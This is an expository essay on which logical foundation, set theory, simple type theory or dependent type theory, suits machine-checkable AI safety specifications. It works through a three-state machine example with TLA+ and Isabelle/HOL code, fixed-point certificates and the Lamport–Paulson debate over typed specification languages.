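# Choosing a Logical Foundation for Machine-Checkable AI Safety Specifications

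## What a machine-checkable safety specification is, and where the logic comes in

A machine-checkable safety specification states precisely, in a formal logic, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. This lets a computer program check a proof that the system behaves acceptably, so nobody has to read the proof line by line. Engineers have used such specifications for processors, compilers and aircraft controllers. Some AI safety researchers want to use them for AI systems, and for the software and control systems that AI now produces faster than people can review them. Any such specification needs a foundation, which is a basic logic whose axioms and rules underlie all the definitions and proofs. The three main candidates are set theory, simple type theory and dependent type theory.

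### World model, specification, certificate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework that the specification belongs to in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testers can find failures, but when they stop finding them, nobody knows how many remain. Evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. For systems that could do serious damage, Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative safety claim supported by an argument, which is closer to what regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants.

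The proposal has three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment, including what is uncertain about it. The specification defines which behaviours are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. A small program can check the certificate.

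The specification includes a world model because most of what people care about happens outside the computer. The claim "the controller never chooses full power when the warning light is on" concerns only inputs and outputs, so one could check it from the controller's code alone. But "the plant rarely fails" is about outcomes, and it has no precise meaning until someone has written down how the plant responds to the controller.

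Dalrymple and colleagues give the definition in symbols in an appendix. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations.

- A policy π takes everything the system has seen and done so far and returns a probability distribution over actions: π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). The star means "a finite sequence of any length".
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next: m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right.
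- A specification assigns to each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to write down the world model m. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit so that other people can criticize them. That seems right. They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out elaborate plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a system may predict its surroundings very well without anyone being able to extract a readable model from it.

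The largest effort to build tools for this is the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that because of the pace of AI progress, the agency would invest less in specialised AI systems and more in a general mathematical toolkit for future AI. By May 2026, when Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* restated the programme's thesis, the programme had moved £18 million from training models to tooling and planned for large numbers of AI agents to write the formal proofs. These proofs would be about world models that must cover random and continuous change. If machines are to write proofs on that scale, choosing which logic they use is a practical decision.

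### A machine with three states

The running example is a machine with three states: Normal, Strained and Failed. At each step, a controller observes the current state and picks one of the actions available in it.

| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | run | Strained with probability 0.01, otherwise Normal |
| Strained | run | Failed with probability 0.1, otherwise Strained |
| Strained | cool | Failed with probability 0.001, otherwise Normal |
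| Failed | off | Failed |

No other combination is possible, so the controller cannot cool a machine in the Normal state or run one that has failed. Mathematicians call this kind of world model a Markov decision process (MDP).

The specification is that, starting in Normal, the probability of failure within 100 steps is at most 0.001. In terms of the definition above, the number is that probability and the permissible range is 0 to 0.001.

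Consider first the careful controller, which runs in Normal and cools in Strained. Write p(t) for the probability that the machine is Strained after t steps. It starts in Normal, so p(0) = 0. Cooling always takes the machine out of Strained, so the only way to be Strained after t steps is to have been Normal one step earlier and to have had the 0.01 bad luck. Hence p(t) ≤ 0.01 for every t from 1 on. The machine can fail at step t + 1 only if it was Strained after step t, and then with probability 0.001, so failure at exactly that step has probability 0.001 × p(t). It can enter Failed only once, so the probabilities for the different steps add up. There are 100 of them, for t = 0 to t = 99, and the one for t = 0 is zero. The total is at most

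99 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00099,

which is below 0.001. The careful controller meets the specification.

Now take the controller that runs whenever it can, and switches off only after failure. The machine certainly fails within 100 steps if it becomes Strained within the first 50 and then fails within 50 more. The chance of becoming Strained within 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.395. The chance of failing within 50 steps of that is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.995. Their product is a little over 0.39, so this controller misses the target by a factor of at least 390. (The exact probability is about 0.59, but the specification needs only the bound.)

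The careful controller passes narrowly, with a true failure probability of about 0.00098. A proof is worth the effort here because a tester who could only watch the machine would need several million runs of 100 steps each to be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below 0.001.

However, the proof is only as reliable as the table. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably meets an n-step specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 0.990, which allows a failure probability of up to about 1%, ten times what the specification permits.

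### What a certificate looks like

A program cannot check a paragraph of English, so the hand proof needs another form. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) give one in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. To show that a bad state is unlikely to be reached, their certificate assigns each state s a number x(s), a claimed upper limit on the probability of ever reaching the bad state from s. The checker makes one comparison per state. The bad state's number must be 1, and every other state's number must be at least the average of its successors' numbers, weighted by the probability of moving to each. If every comparison holds, the limits are correct, because the true probabilities are the smallest solution of the corresponding equations and, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any numbers that pass the test are at least as large as that solution.

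Their certificates concern reaching the bad state at any time, and over an unlimited time every controller of the three-state machine fails with probability 1. The remedy is to make the clock part of the state. With k steps left, for k from 0 to 100, there are 303 combined states, and for the careful controller the following numbers work when k is at least 2:

- Normal with k steps left: (k − 1) / 100,000
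- Strained with k steps left: 0.001 + (k − 2) / 100,000
- Failed: 1

With one step left, the numbers for Normal and Strained are 0 and 0.001, and with none left both are 0. The check for Strained is that 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (k − 2) / 100,000 does not exceed the number in the list, which is true. The check for Normal is just as short. The entry for Normal with 100 steps left is 99 / 100,000, or 0.00099 again. A program can confirm all these numbers with a few hundred multiplications, without any information about how they were found.

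That separation matters because the programs that find such numbers make mistakes. Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a mature tool for calculating probabilities in MDPs, and the certificates exposed bugs in their new code while they were writing it. One standard algorithm, using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, produced many invalid certificates solely because of rounding. With an exact method and a more careful version of the floating-point one, they obtained valid certificates for 396 of 447 test problems. They did not verify the code that reads in the files or the code that translates a model from its source language into an MDP, so a certificate that was correct for the wrong MDP would still have passed.

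### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

The comparisons in the checker are arithmetic, but the claim that passing them bounds the probability of failure is a theorem about all MDPs and all their infinite paths, and it needs a proof. Chatterjee and colleagues proved it in a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people or AI systems. They then generated the checker's code from the verified definitions. For systems with no convenient finite table, the proof in the proof assistant may be the whole certificate.

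A proof assistant is a large program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. In most systems users write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "do induction on k". According to the Lean reference manual, each tactic produces a term in the core logic, and the kernel only checks these terms, so a faulty tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. The developers of the Rocq Prover (called Coq until recently) follow the same principle, which they call the de Bruijn criterion. Kernels differ a good deal in size and design, but they can be very small. Dalrymple and colleagues mention checkers of a few hundred lines.

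Hardly anyone starts from the bare logic. People build on a library, which is a stock of definitions and theorems that have already been checked. Lean's main library is Mathlib. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) puts it at more than 1.6 million lines. Isabelle has the Archive of Formal Proofs, which is organised like a journal and open to submissions from anyone. Anyone formalising the three-state specification will take real numbers, finite sums and probability distributions from a library, and will therefore depend on how its contributors defined them.

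*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written formal mathematics, explains that when the kernel accepts a proof, we learn that a particular formal statement follows from the stated logic, axioms and earlier results. Whether that statement says what its author meant is a separate question, called statement fidelity. If someone types 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the chance that running a Strained machine makes it fail, every later proof may still be flawless, and the kernel will accept it. Miranda still considers this a good trade, because a person can check a short statement far more easily than a long proof, but also calls a valid proof of a wrong statement "worse than no proof at all". Ammann expects the problem to grow in relative terms, because as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them,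 which people will have to audit carefully.

A logic for AI safety specifications must be simple enough for a small kernel to check its proofs, and clear enough for people to write down what they mean and notice when they have written something else.

### Three foundations, and the tools that use them

In set theory, every object is a set, membership is the basic relation, and a function such as a controller is a set of ordered pairs. The standard version is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. The main proof-checking systems based on set theory are Mizar, Metamath (through its database set.mm) and Isabelle/ZF.

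In simple type theory, also called higher-order logic or HOL, every term has a type, such as "state" or "real number", and types cannot depend on values. The main systems based on it are Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light.

In dependent type theory, types can depend on values. For example, lists of length n form a separate type for each number n. The main systems based on this theory are Lean and Rocq.

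People often confuse the logical foundation with the tool. Wenzel, Paulson and Nipkow's *The Isabelle Framework* describes Isabelle as a generic framework with a minimal core, in which users define other logics by stating their rules as axioms. Isabelle/HOL, which uses simple type theory, and Isabelle/ZF, which uses set theory, are both built this way, so "verified in Isabelle" does not identify the foundation. In practice it nearly always means Isabelle/HOL, which has far more users and a much larger library.

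Lean and Rocq are two programs with separate kernels, but their logics belong to the same family. Rocq's logic is called the Predicative, Polymorphic and Cumulative Calculus of Inductive Constructions, and it goes back to a calculus by Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet. Lean's logic is closely related but has some different rules, so a proof does not carry over directly from one to the other.

Some systems don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. PVS, for example, adds types such as "the real numbers other than zero" to higher-order logic, and Jiang and colleagues warn against placing it at a midpoint between HOL and dependent type theory. They also treat automation as separate from the logic. If proofs about the three-state machine are quicker in Isabelle/HOL than in Lean, the cause might be simple type theory or twenty years of work on one particular tool.

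### Where the example will strain the logic

Two features of the machine look harmless in ordinary mathematics and cause most of the trouble in formal logic.

The allowed actions depend on the state, so not every function from states to actions is a controller. A controller must choose from one list of actions in Normal and a different list in Strained. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the issue by making every action available in every state. In Chatterjee and colleagues' MDPs, the transition probabilities for an action that is not allowed are all zero, and a separate condition requires the controller to choose only allowed actions. Without that condition, a controller could choose to cool in Normal, where cooling is not allowed. It would then have no next state, so its probability of failing would be zero and it would meet the specification. The foundations differ in where they state such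 a condition and in whether omitting it causes an error.

Histories also have a length. The specification is about the first 100 steps, and a history of 100 steps contains 101 states, which is easy to get wrong. The hand proof splits the run at step t, and the argument about the reckless controller joins a stretch of up to 50 steps to another one. A mathematician keeps track of these lengths without thinking about it, but a formal proof has to state them, either in the type of the history or in a side condition, and each choice causes difficulties later.

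For a machine with three states, any of the foundations will do. The differences begin to matter with larger specifications, and six criteria seem to capture most of them:

1. Hidden errors: how easily a wrong specification, such as one that lets the controller cool in Normal, gets past its author and the checker.
2. Probability and dynamics: how well the foundation copes when the table gives way to continuous quantities, physical motion and sets of possible distributions.
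3. Logical strength: which theorems the axioms can prove at all, and what happens when a specification refers to proofs, including the system's own.
4. Automation: how much of the proving people can hand over to automatic provers and AI systems.
5. Trust in the checker: how much code, and which axioms, one has to believe in before believing a certificate.
6. Library maturity: how much of the necessary mathematics, from probability theory to MDPs, somebody has already formalized and still maintains.

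## Specifications in set theory

Set theory has the smallest vocabulary of the three foundations. It starts with only membership, written x ∈ y, so anyone who writes a specification in it must build everything else out of sets, including the controller, the probabilities and the 100 steps.

### Pairs, numbers, functions and sequences

The standard constructions look odd, but they work:

- The ordered pair ⟨a, b⟩ is the set {{a}, {a, b}}. Unlike plain {a, b}, it preserves the information about which component comes first.
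- The number 0 is the empty set, and n is {0, …, n − 1}. So 3 is {0, 1, 2}.
- A function is a set of ordered pairs, no two of which have the same first component. The first components form its domain.
- A sequence of length n is a function with domain {0, …, n − 1}.

From the natural numbers one can construct the integers, the rationals (as classes of pairs of integers) and the reals. One common construction represents each real number as the set of all rationals below it.

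ZFC allows the set {x ∈ S : P(x)} only when S is already a set. If any collection could be a set, one could form the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't (Russell's paradox).

Specification writers seldom deal with these encodings. The best-known specification language based on set theory is TLA+, which Leslie Lamport designed for concurrent and distributed algorithms. As Merz explains in *The Specification Language TLA+*, the language takes functions as primitive and treats pairs and longer tuples as functions, whereas set theory usually defines functions as sets of pairs. Its users need to know only the laws that functions obey.

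### The three-state machine as a formula

In a notation close to TLA+, the states, the actions and the controllers look like this:

```
State   ≜ {"Normal", "Strained", "Failed"}
Action  ≜ {"run", "cool", "off"}

Allowed ≜ [s ∈ State ↦ IF s = "Normal" THEN {"run"}
                       ELSE IF s = "Strained" THEN {"run", "cool"}
                       ELSE {"off"}]

Controller ≜ {c ∈ [State → Action] : ∀ s ∈ State : c[s] ∈ Allowed[s]}
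```

The sign ≜ introduces a definition. The expression [s ∈ State ↦ …] is the function that maps each state s to whatever follows the arrow. [State → Action] is the set of all functions from states to actions, and c[s] is the value of c at s.

Of the 27 functions from three states to three actions, only the careful controller and the reckless one satisfy the condition in the last line. Mathematicians call a set like Controller a dependent product, meaning the set of all functions whose value at each s comes from a set that depends on s. The definition of a controller therefore includes the rule that it may not cool a Normal machine, so nobody has to remember to add the rule later.

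The table of probabilities becomes a function too, with entries such as Chance["Strained"]["cool"]["Failed"] = 0.001. For each state s, the domain of Chance[s] is Allowed[s], so there is no entry for cooling in Normal. The rest of the specification is about histories:

```
History(n)   ≜ [0..(n−1) → State]

Weight(c, h) ≜ Product(i ∈ 0..99 : Chance[h[i]][c[h[i]]][h[i+1]])

Fail(c)      ≜ Sum(h ∈ History(101), h[0] = "Normal", h[100] = "Failed" :
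                   Weight(c, h))

Safe(c)      ≜ c ∈ Controller ∧ Fail(c) ≤ 0.001
```

A 100-step run is a member of History(101). Fail(c) adds up the probabilities of all histories that start in Normal and end in Failed. A failed machine stays failed, so checking the last state is enough. The sum has 3⁹⁹ terms, about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷. That is too many to evaluate one by one, but the sum is finite, so the definition needs no theory of infinite paths. If Careful is the careful controller written as such a function, the claim to prove is Safe(Careful), and the earlier hand calculation is the core of a proof.

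The probability has to be expressed in the ordinary mathematics because the temporal part of TLA+ cannot express it. In a 2024 draft of a textbook, Lamport counts a program as correct if every possible execution has the desired properties. By that standard the three-state machine is incorrect, since some of its executions fail.

Nothing above declares a type. TLA+ users typically write a formula such as state ∈ State, often under the name TypeOK, and then prove or check that it holds throughout every execution. Merz's *Formal specification and verification* does this for a queue, where the type claim is a theorem alongside the others. A drawback of this freedom is that a formula can be well formed even when it refers to a value that no axiom determines. For example, TLA+'s library numbers the elements of a sequence from 1, so h[0] would be such a value if someone took histories from that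 library but kept the condition h[0] = "Normal".

### Lamport and Paulson's argument

In 1995 Lamport wrote a note, *Types Considered Harmful*, which argued that types are harmful in formalizing mathematics, whatever their merits in programming languages. He submitted it to a journal, where one of the referees was Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle. They wrote the final version together, *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?* (Lamport and Paulson, 1999). Another referee was supposed to join them, but was too strongly in favour of types for the collaboration to work. The journal's editors labelled the paper a polemic.

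"Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?" begins with evidence that type systems are hard to get right. Suppose the array A is indexed by natural numbers and i − j is negative. In ordinary logic, A[i − j] = A[i − j] is still true, because everything equals itself. Lamport and Paulson checked whether it is true in well-known textbooks that use types. Two of the books gave no answer. The rules in another made the formula illegal, which is defensible, but they also made "if i − j ≥ 0 then A[i − j] = A[i − j]" illegal. This makes it awkward to reason about a program that checks an index before using it.

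Types can also change what a formula means. For example, the step n′ = n − 1, where n′ is the value of n after the step, is always possible if n is an integer. If n is a natural number, the declaration adds the assumption that n′ is at least 0, so the step is impossible at n = 0. Lamport once missed this and wrote incorrect proofs for several algorithms. A similar mistake is possible in untyped set theory, where n = n′ + 1 does not imply n′ = n − 1 because n′ might not be a number.

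More refined type systems can handle the array. PVS, for instance, lets users define types such as "non-empty list", so that taking the tail of an empty list is a type error. But the type checker then has to prove that the list is non-empty, which no algorithm can always do. Lamport and Paulson argue that for some programs, the type declarations will have to contain much of the invariant that the correctness proof needs, so type checking becomes a large part of the proof. The added complexity also led to errors in PVS that let it prove false statements.

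The case for sets is that they are simpler and more flexible than types. A definition in set theory is only an abbreviation, so it can never introduce a contradiction. The paper's best practical example is a specification of a distributed system in which a node receives one kind of message and sends out other kinds with many of the same fields. In set theory, a single operator called Copy transfers all the shared fields. A simple type system would need a separate Copy for each pair of message types. Its users would probably define one message type with every possible field and ignore the irrelevant ones, which would remove most of the benefit of having types.

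However, Lamport and Paulson concede that types help once a machine checks them. They think a proof would soon expose any error a type checker finds, but most specifications are never accompanied by a proof, and for those the type checker may be the only check. Types also save work in mechanical proofs. To apply r + s = s + r to x + 1 and y, an untyped prover must first show that x + 1 is a real number, which a type checker establishes automatically.

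They propose keeping set theory as the foundation and adding type annotations that a separate program checks. The annotations would not affect the meaning of the specification. Users could choose different type systems for different parts and ignore a warning when they knew better. They acknowledged in 1999 that this was a research project.

The argument rests on well-chosen examples and the authors' experience, and they acknowledge that the record of existing verification systems favoured neither side. They set constructive type theories aside as complicated, cumbersome and not widely used, a judgement that holds up poorly now that the family includes Rocq and Lean, with its large library Mathlib.

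### Where the two authors differ

The joint paper states that both authors share its views. Their separate writings put the weight in different places.

Lamport (1995) completely rewrote the first note as *Types are Not Harmless*, concluding that types do more harm than good in a formal system for mathematics. He also argued that type checking is redundant. A formula is sensible if its truth never depends on a nonsensical value such as 1/0. If no axiom constrains a value, we can't prove a theorem that depends on it, so every theorem we prove is sensible. This works well for the three-state machine. If a controller cools in Normal, its failure probability depends on the missing entry Chance["Normal"]["cool"], so nobody can prove that the probability is at most 0.001. But the argument requires the logic to leave such values unspecified, which not every system does.

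Paulson had built a proof assistant for set theory and repeatedly remarked on how much work it was. Paulson's *Set Theory for Verification* (2000), which first appeared in 1993, calls Lamport's view "unproven but deserving investigation" and warns that set theory is harder to automate than type theory. In *Mizar* (2026), Paulson writes that some sort of typed language is "definitely necessary" for mathematics, because you can't get far if you have to worry about whether 5 happens to be a group. That doesn't contradict the joint paper, since the types could still be layered on top of set theory. But Lamport regards types as an optional tool, and Paulson no longer seems to agree.

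### Is 3 a member of π?

The question "Is 3 ∈ π?" is well formed in ZFC, but its answer depends on the encoding, and no mathematician would want either answer as a theorem. Suppose π is encoded as the set of all rationals less than π. If the natural numbers are among the rationals, then 3 ∈ π is true and 4 ∈ π is false. If rationals are instead infinite classes of pairs, then 3, encoded as the finite set {0, 1, 2}, is not one of them, and 3 ∈ π is false.

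In *Set Theory with Type Restrictions* (1973), the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn allows that very many things can be coded as sets, even Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, but objects that the codings are arbitrary. It makes no sense to intersect the even integers with the ways of constructing a regular 17-sided polygon until someone states the codings.

Lamport and Paulson reply that the definitions make no practical difference. If people reason about numbers only from the usual axioms of arithmetic, they will never prove 3 ∈ 4, even though it follows from the encoding. Paulson (2022), in *Types versus sets (and what about categories?)*, compares this to the way computers store pictures and films as strings of bits. The same string could in principle be both, but this doesn't bother anyone, and no one concludes that a film is nothing but bits. The purpose of the set-theoretic encoding is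 to show that the constructions are safe to use.

This seems sufficient as a reply about the nature of numbers, but a more practical worry for specifications is that nothing flags a category mistake. Suppose someone codes run, cool and off as 0, 1 and 2. Then the set {run, cool} is {0, 1}, which is 2, the code for off. Now suppose the condition on controllers is mistyped as c[s] = Allowed[s], with an equals sign in place of ∈. A type checker would reject this formula because it compares an action with a set of actions. In set theory it is an ordinary formula, and the action off satisfies it in the Strained state. No action satisfies it in the Failed state, so the set Controller is empty.

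Lamport and Paulson expect proofs to catch type errors, but whether a proof would expose this one depends on the goal. If the goal were Safe(Careful), the attempt to show that Careful is a controller would fail at once. If the goal is instead "every controller that always cools a Strained machine is safe", it is trivially true because there are no controllers at all, and an automatic prover would return a proof in moments. This exception matters when machines write the proofs and people read only the statements.

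Types are far from a complete remedy, though. In *The Specification Language TLA+*, Merz presents a specification of a program that shares resources among clients. The model checker explored all 400 states of a small instance and found no violation of the stated properties, but the specification was wrong. It required clients to return resources even before they had received everything they had requested, whereas the informal requirements obliged them to do so only afterwards. Any ordinary type checker would have accepted the faulty condition. Merz recommends checking many properties, including trivial ones and some that should fail, so that the tool has to produce an execution in which each action happens. Asking for one example of a controller would likewise have exposed the empty set.

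Untyped notation also makes people write more. In 2016 the logician Harvey Friedman suggested on a mailing list that mathematicians manage without types by adding "where a, b and c are real numbers". Paulson (2016), in *Formal Math Without Types?*, answered that types take care of this. In an untyped system, the law (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) is conditional on three membership statements, which someone must prove at each use. Kolodynski (2011), on the mailing list of a library built on Isabelle/ZF, had called such clutter more a problem of presentation than of foundations. Software can hide the qualifiers from readers, but Kolodynski conceded that writers may still have to supply them.

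### TLA+, Mizar, Metamath and Isabelle/ZF

All four systems can express the dependent product of controllers, and they differ mostly in what they add to bare sets.

| System | Set theory | Roughly how to state that c is a controller | Where typing comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | a variant of ZFC | c ∈ Controller, defined as above | formulas such as TypeOK, which users prove or check |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck, which adds very large sets | c is an admissible Function of State, Action | soft types |
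| Metamath (set.mm) | ZFC | c ∈ ⨉ s ∈ State, Allowed(s) | membership conditions in each theorem |
| Isabelle/ZF | ZF, with choice as an optional axiom | c ∈ PROD s:State. Allowed(s) | membership conditions in each theorem |

TLA+ is the set-theoretic specification language that engineers use. Lamport reports users at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and says a typical specification is 200 to 2,000 lines long, nearly all of it ordinary mathematics. Most users never write proofs and instead run a model checker, which goes through every possible execution of a small instance. This catches many errors but produces no certificate for the full-sized system. TLA+ also has a proof system, but Lamport concedes that machine-checked proofs take more time than engineers generally have.

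Mizar comes closest to the annotations that Lamport and Paulson wanted, and it predates their paper. Naumowicz (2025) dates Mizar's first public presentation to November 1973. A soft type is a property of sets that the system tracks. An object can have many soft types and can gain new ones when someone proves a theorem about it. Users can combine adjectives, as in "finite abelian group". Once they have proved that every cyclic group is abelian, Mizar applies the fact automatically. Paulson thinks Mizar handles this kind of reasoning more naturally than any other proof assistant.

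Mizar also requires every type to have at least one member. Before anyone could use "admissible Function of State, Action" as a type, they would have to prove that such a function exists. With the mistyped equals sign, the proof would fail, so Mizar would catch the error that slipped through in plain set theory. However, *654* (Friedman, 2016) quotes a 2016 message in which Paulson wrote that nobody had managed to duplicate Mizar's type system, and that Mizar itself had not kept up technologically with modern systems.

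Metamath takes simplicity furthest. Its checker does little more than substitute expressions for variables, and the database set.mm supplies the logic and the axioms of ZFC as text. Theorems include their conditions explicitly. For example, the commutative law for addition begins "if A and B are complex numbers". The database constructs the complex numbers from sets once, then restates their basic laws as a new starting point. Later proofs use these laws without relying on the construction, as Lamport and Paulson recommend.

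Isabelle/ZF has convenient notation for products and functions but limited support for arithmetic. Paulson acknowledged in a 2016 message on typeless mathematics that Isabelle/ZF had constructions of some enormous infinite cardinals but not of the number ½. This is a problem for the three-state machine, whose specification needs the number 0.001.

Work in Megalodon, a newer system based on higher-order set theory with a minimal library, suggests that set theory remains workable when AI writes the proofs. Paulson's slides *AI and Isabelle* report that Josef Urban used ChatGPT and Claude to formalize a large part of a standard topology textbook in Megalodon, producing 130,000 lines in about three months.

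### A scale from untyped to typed

Even ZFC isn't entirely untyped. Lamport and Paulson point out that one could describe it as having two types, sets and formulas, since the union of a set and a formula isn't allowed. Isabelle/ZF gives sets and formulas separate types in this way. So-called untyped set theory has so few types that they hardly restrict anything.

In a 1973 paper, de Bruijn explored how many types to add. He described two ways to do set theory in AUTOMATH, an early family of languages he had designed for machine-checked mathematics, in which types can depend on values. One is to introduce a single type SET and write down the usual axioms for it. The other is to start with many types, such as numbers and points, and let a set be a collection of things of the same type. In the second approach, x ∈ x is not a formula, and neither is 3 ∈ π if π has the type of a number.

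If SET is the only type, a controller is a set, and "c is a controller" is a proposition that someone must prove. If Controller is itself a type, a simple algorithm may be able to confirm that c belongs to it. De Bruijn thought that using types liberally allows more automation and avoids unnatural encodings, and he noted that anyone who does so can still introduce SET as a type.

Paulson's *Set theory with types* (November 2025) takes up this last point. Paulson works mainly with typed sets in higher-order logic and considers ZF much too large for any imaginable purpose. But ideas such as transfinite numbers sometimes turn up in unexpected places, and then one can follow de Bruijn's suggestion and add a type of ZF sets, with its axioms, to the typed system. An Isabelle/HOL library does this and also links the ZF sets to the existing types, so the real numbers don't have to be constructed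 again in ZF.

For finite state machines, Paulson recommends a more modest addition, the type of hereditarily finite sets. These are finite sets whose members are finite sets, whose members are also finite sets, and so on. They allow pairs, lists, functions between finite sets, and the free mixing of different kinds of object that makes untyped set theory convenient. Higher-order logic can define them without new axioms. The whole three-state specification fits inside this type, including the probabilities, because every number in the table is rational. But the type contains no real numbers, so it would not be enough for a machine whose temperature varied continuously.

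## Specifications in simple type theory

Simple type theory starts from functions instead of sets. A controller is a function from states to actions, and the type checker rejects any formula that compares an action with a set of actions. But the type of a function's result can't depend on its argument, so "an action allowed in state s" is not a type. The rule that a controller picks only allowed actions has to be stated outside the controller's type.

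### Church's logic

The logic behind Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light is more than eighty years old. Church (1940), in *A Formulation of the Simple Theory of Types*, started with two base types, one for propositions and one for individuals. If α and β are types, there is also a type of functions from α to β, which Isabelle writes as α ⇒ β. Terms take three forms:

- a variable or constant, which has a fixed type
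- λx. t, the function that maps x to t (if x has type α and t has type β, this has type α ⇒ β)
- f a, the function f applied to a, which is legal only if a has the type that f expects

A function of two arguments is a function that returns another function. A set of things of type α is a function from α to truth values, so x ∈ A means that A returns "true" for x. This blocks Russell's paradox, because asking whether A is a member of itself would mean applying A to A, and A would need to have both type α and type α ⇒ bool.

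Church took negation, "or", "for all" and a choice operator as primitive, and defined x = y to mean that everything true of x is true of y. HOL Light instead takes equality as primitive and defines "P holds for all x" to mean that P equals the function that always returns "true". *HOL Light*, an overview by the system's author, John Harrison, lists three mathematical axioms. The first implies that functions with the same values are equal. The second makes the choice operator return something that satisfies P whenever anything does. The third provides an infinite type. Users then define everything else, including the real numbers, without adding axioms.

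Specification writers can also define new types. According to *Higher-Order Logic*, a chapter of the Isabelle manual, this requires an existing type, a predicate on it, and a proof that at least one member satisfies the predicate. The new type is a copy of the subset that satisfies the predicate, with functions for converting between the new type and the existing one. It can't be empty because the rules for quantifiers let us infer "some x satisfies P" from "all x satisfy P", which would be wrong for an empty type.

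### The three-state machine in Isabelle/HOL

In lightly simplified Isabelle notation, the whole specification is:

```
datatype state  = Normal | Strained | Failed
datatype action = Run | Cool | Off

fun allowed :: "state ⇒ action set" where
  "allowed Normal   = {Run}"
| "allowed Strained = {Run, Cool}"
| "allowed Failed   = {Off}"

fun chance :: "state ⇒ action ⇒ state ⇒ real" where
  "chance Normal   Run  Strained = 0.01"
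| "chance Normal   Run  Normal   = 0.99"
| "chance Strained Run  Failed   = 0.1"
| "chance Strained Run  Strained = 0.9"
| "chance Strained Cool Failed   = 0.001"
| "chance Strained Cool Normal   = 0.999"
| "chance Failed   Off  Failed   = 1"
| "chance _ _ _ = 0"

fun fail :: "(state ⇒ action) ⇒ nat ⇒ state ⇒ real" where
  "fail c 0 s       = (if s = Failed then 1 else 0)"
| "fail c (Suc k) s = (∑t ∈ {Normal, Strained, Failed}.
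                          chance s (c s) t * fail c k t)"

definition admissible :: "(state ⇒ action) ⇒ bool" where
  "admissible c = (∀s. c s ∈ allowed s)"

definition safe :: "(state ⇒ action) ⇒ bool" where
  "safe c = (admissible c ∧ fail c 100 Normal ≤ 0.001)"
```

The double colon gives a type, and Suc k is k + 1. For an admissible controller c, fail c k s is the probability that the machine has failed after k more steps from state s. The certificate in the first section consists of upper bounds on these probabilities.

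Every function in this logic is total, so `chance` must return a number even for cooling a Normal machine, and the last line of its definition makes that number 0. The controller that always cools then has no next state, and Isabelle can prove that `fail (λs. Cool) 100 Normal` is 0. In the set-theoretic version, the corresponding table entry was missing, so nobody could prove anything about that controller's failures. Here, the controller would count as safe if the last definition did not also require it to be `admissible`.

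That hypothesis has to accompany every lemma that needs it. For example, a failed machine stays failed:

```
lemma failed_stays: "admissible c ⟹ fail c k Failed = 1"
```

Without the hypothesis the lemma is false, because a controller that tries to run a failed machine has `fail c 1 Failed = 0`. The proof has to unpack `admissible` to show that c chooses Off in the Failed state before it can use the table. The lemma that the probabilities of the next states add up to 1 also needs the hypothesis.

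Anyone who applies such a lemma to a particular controller has to show that the controller is admissible. For the careful controller this means checking three states, which Isabelle does automatically. But suppose a supervisor follows controller c when the machine is Strained and controller d otherwise. Then someone has to prove that the combination is admissible if c and d are, and do the same for every other way of combining controllers. These proofs are not hard, but someone has to state each fact and make sure the automation finds it.

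One alternative is to define a new type:

```
typedef controller = "{c. ∀s. c s ∈ allowed s}"
```

Isabelle accepts this definition once the user has proved that the set has a member, such as the careful controller. The lemmas then no longer need the hypothesis. However, a `controller` is no longer a function, so one writes `Rep_controller c s` instead of `c s`, and each new controller needs a proof that it belongs to the set. As in Mizar, the proof that the type has a member is a useful check. If someone had typed `allowed Failed = {}`, Isabelle would reject the type but still accept the predicate `admissible`.

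The new type works only for this one machine. In a theorem about all machines, `allowed` is a variable, and no type can depend on it, so general theorems have to use the predicate instead.

### Polymorphism, type classes and locales

Users of simple type theory have several ways to make up for what the types can't express. The oldest is polymorphism, which lets types contain variables. Isabelle marks these with an apostrophe, so `'a list` is the type of lists whose elements have type `'a`, for any type `'a`. A theorem about machines with states of type `'s` and actions of type `'a` applies to the three-state machine when `state` replaces `'s` and `action` replaces `'a`.

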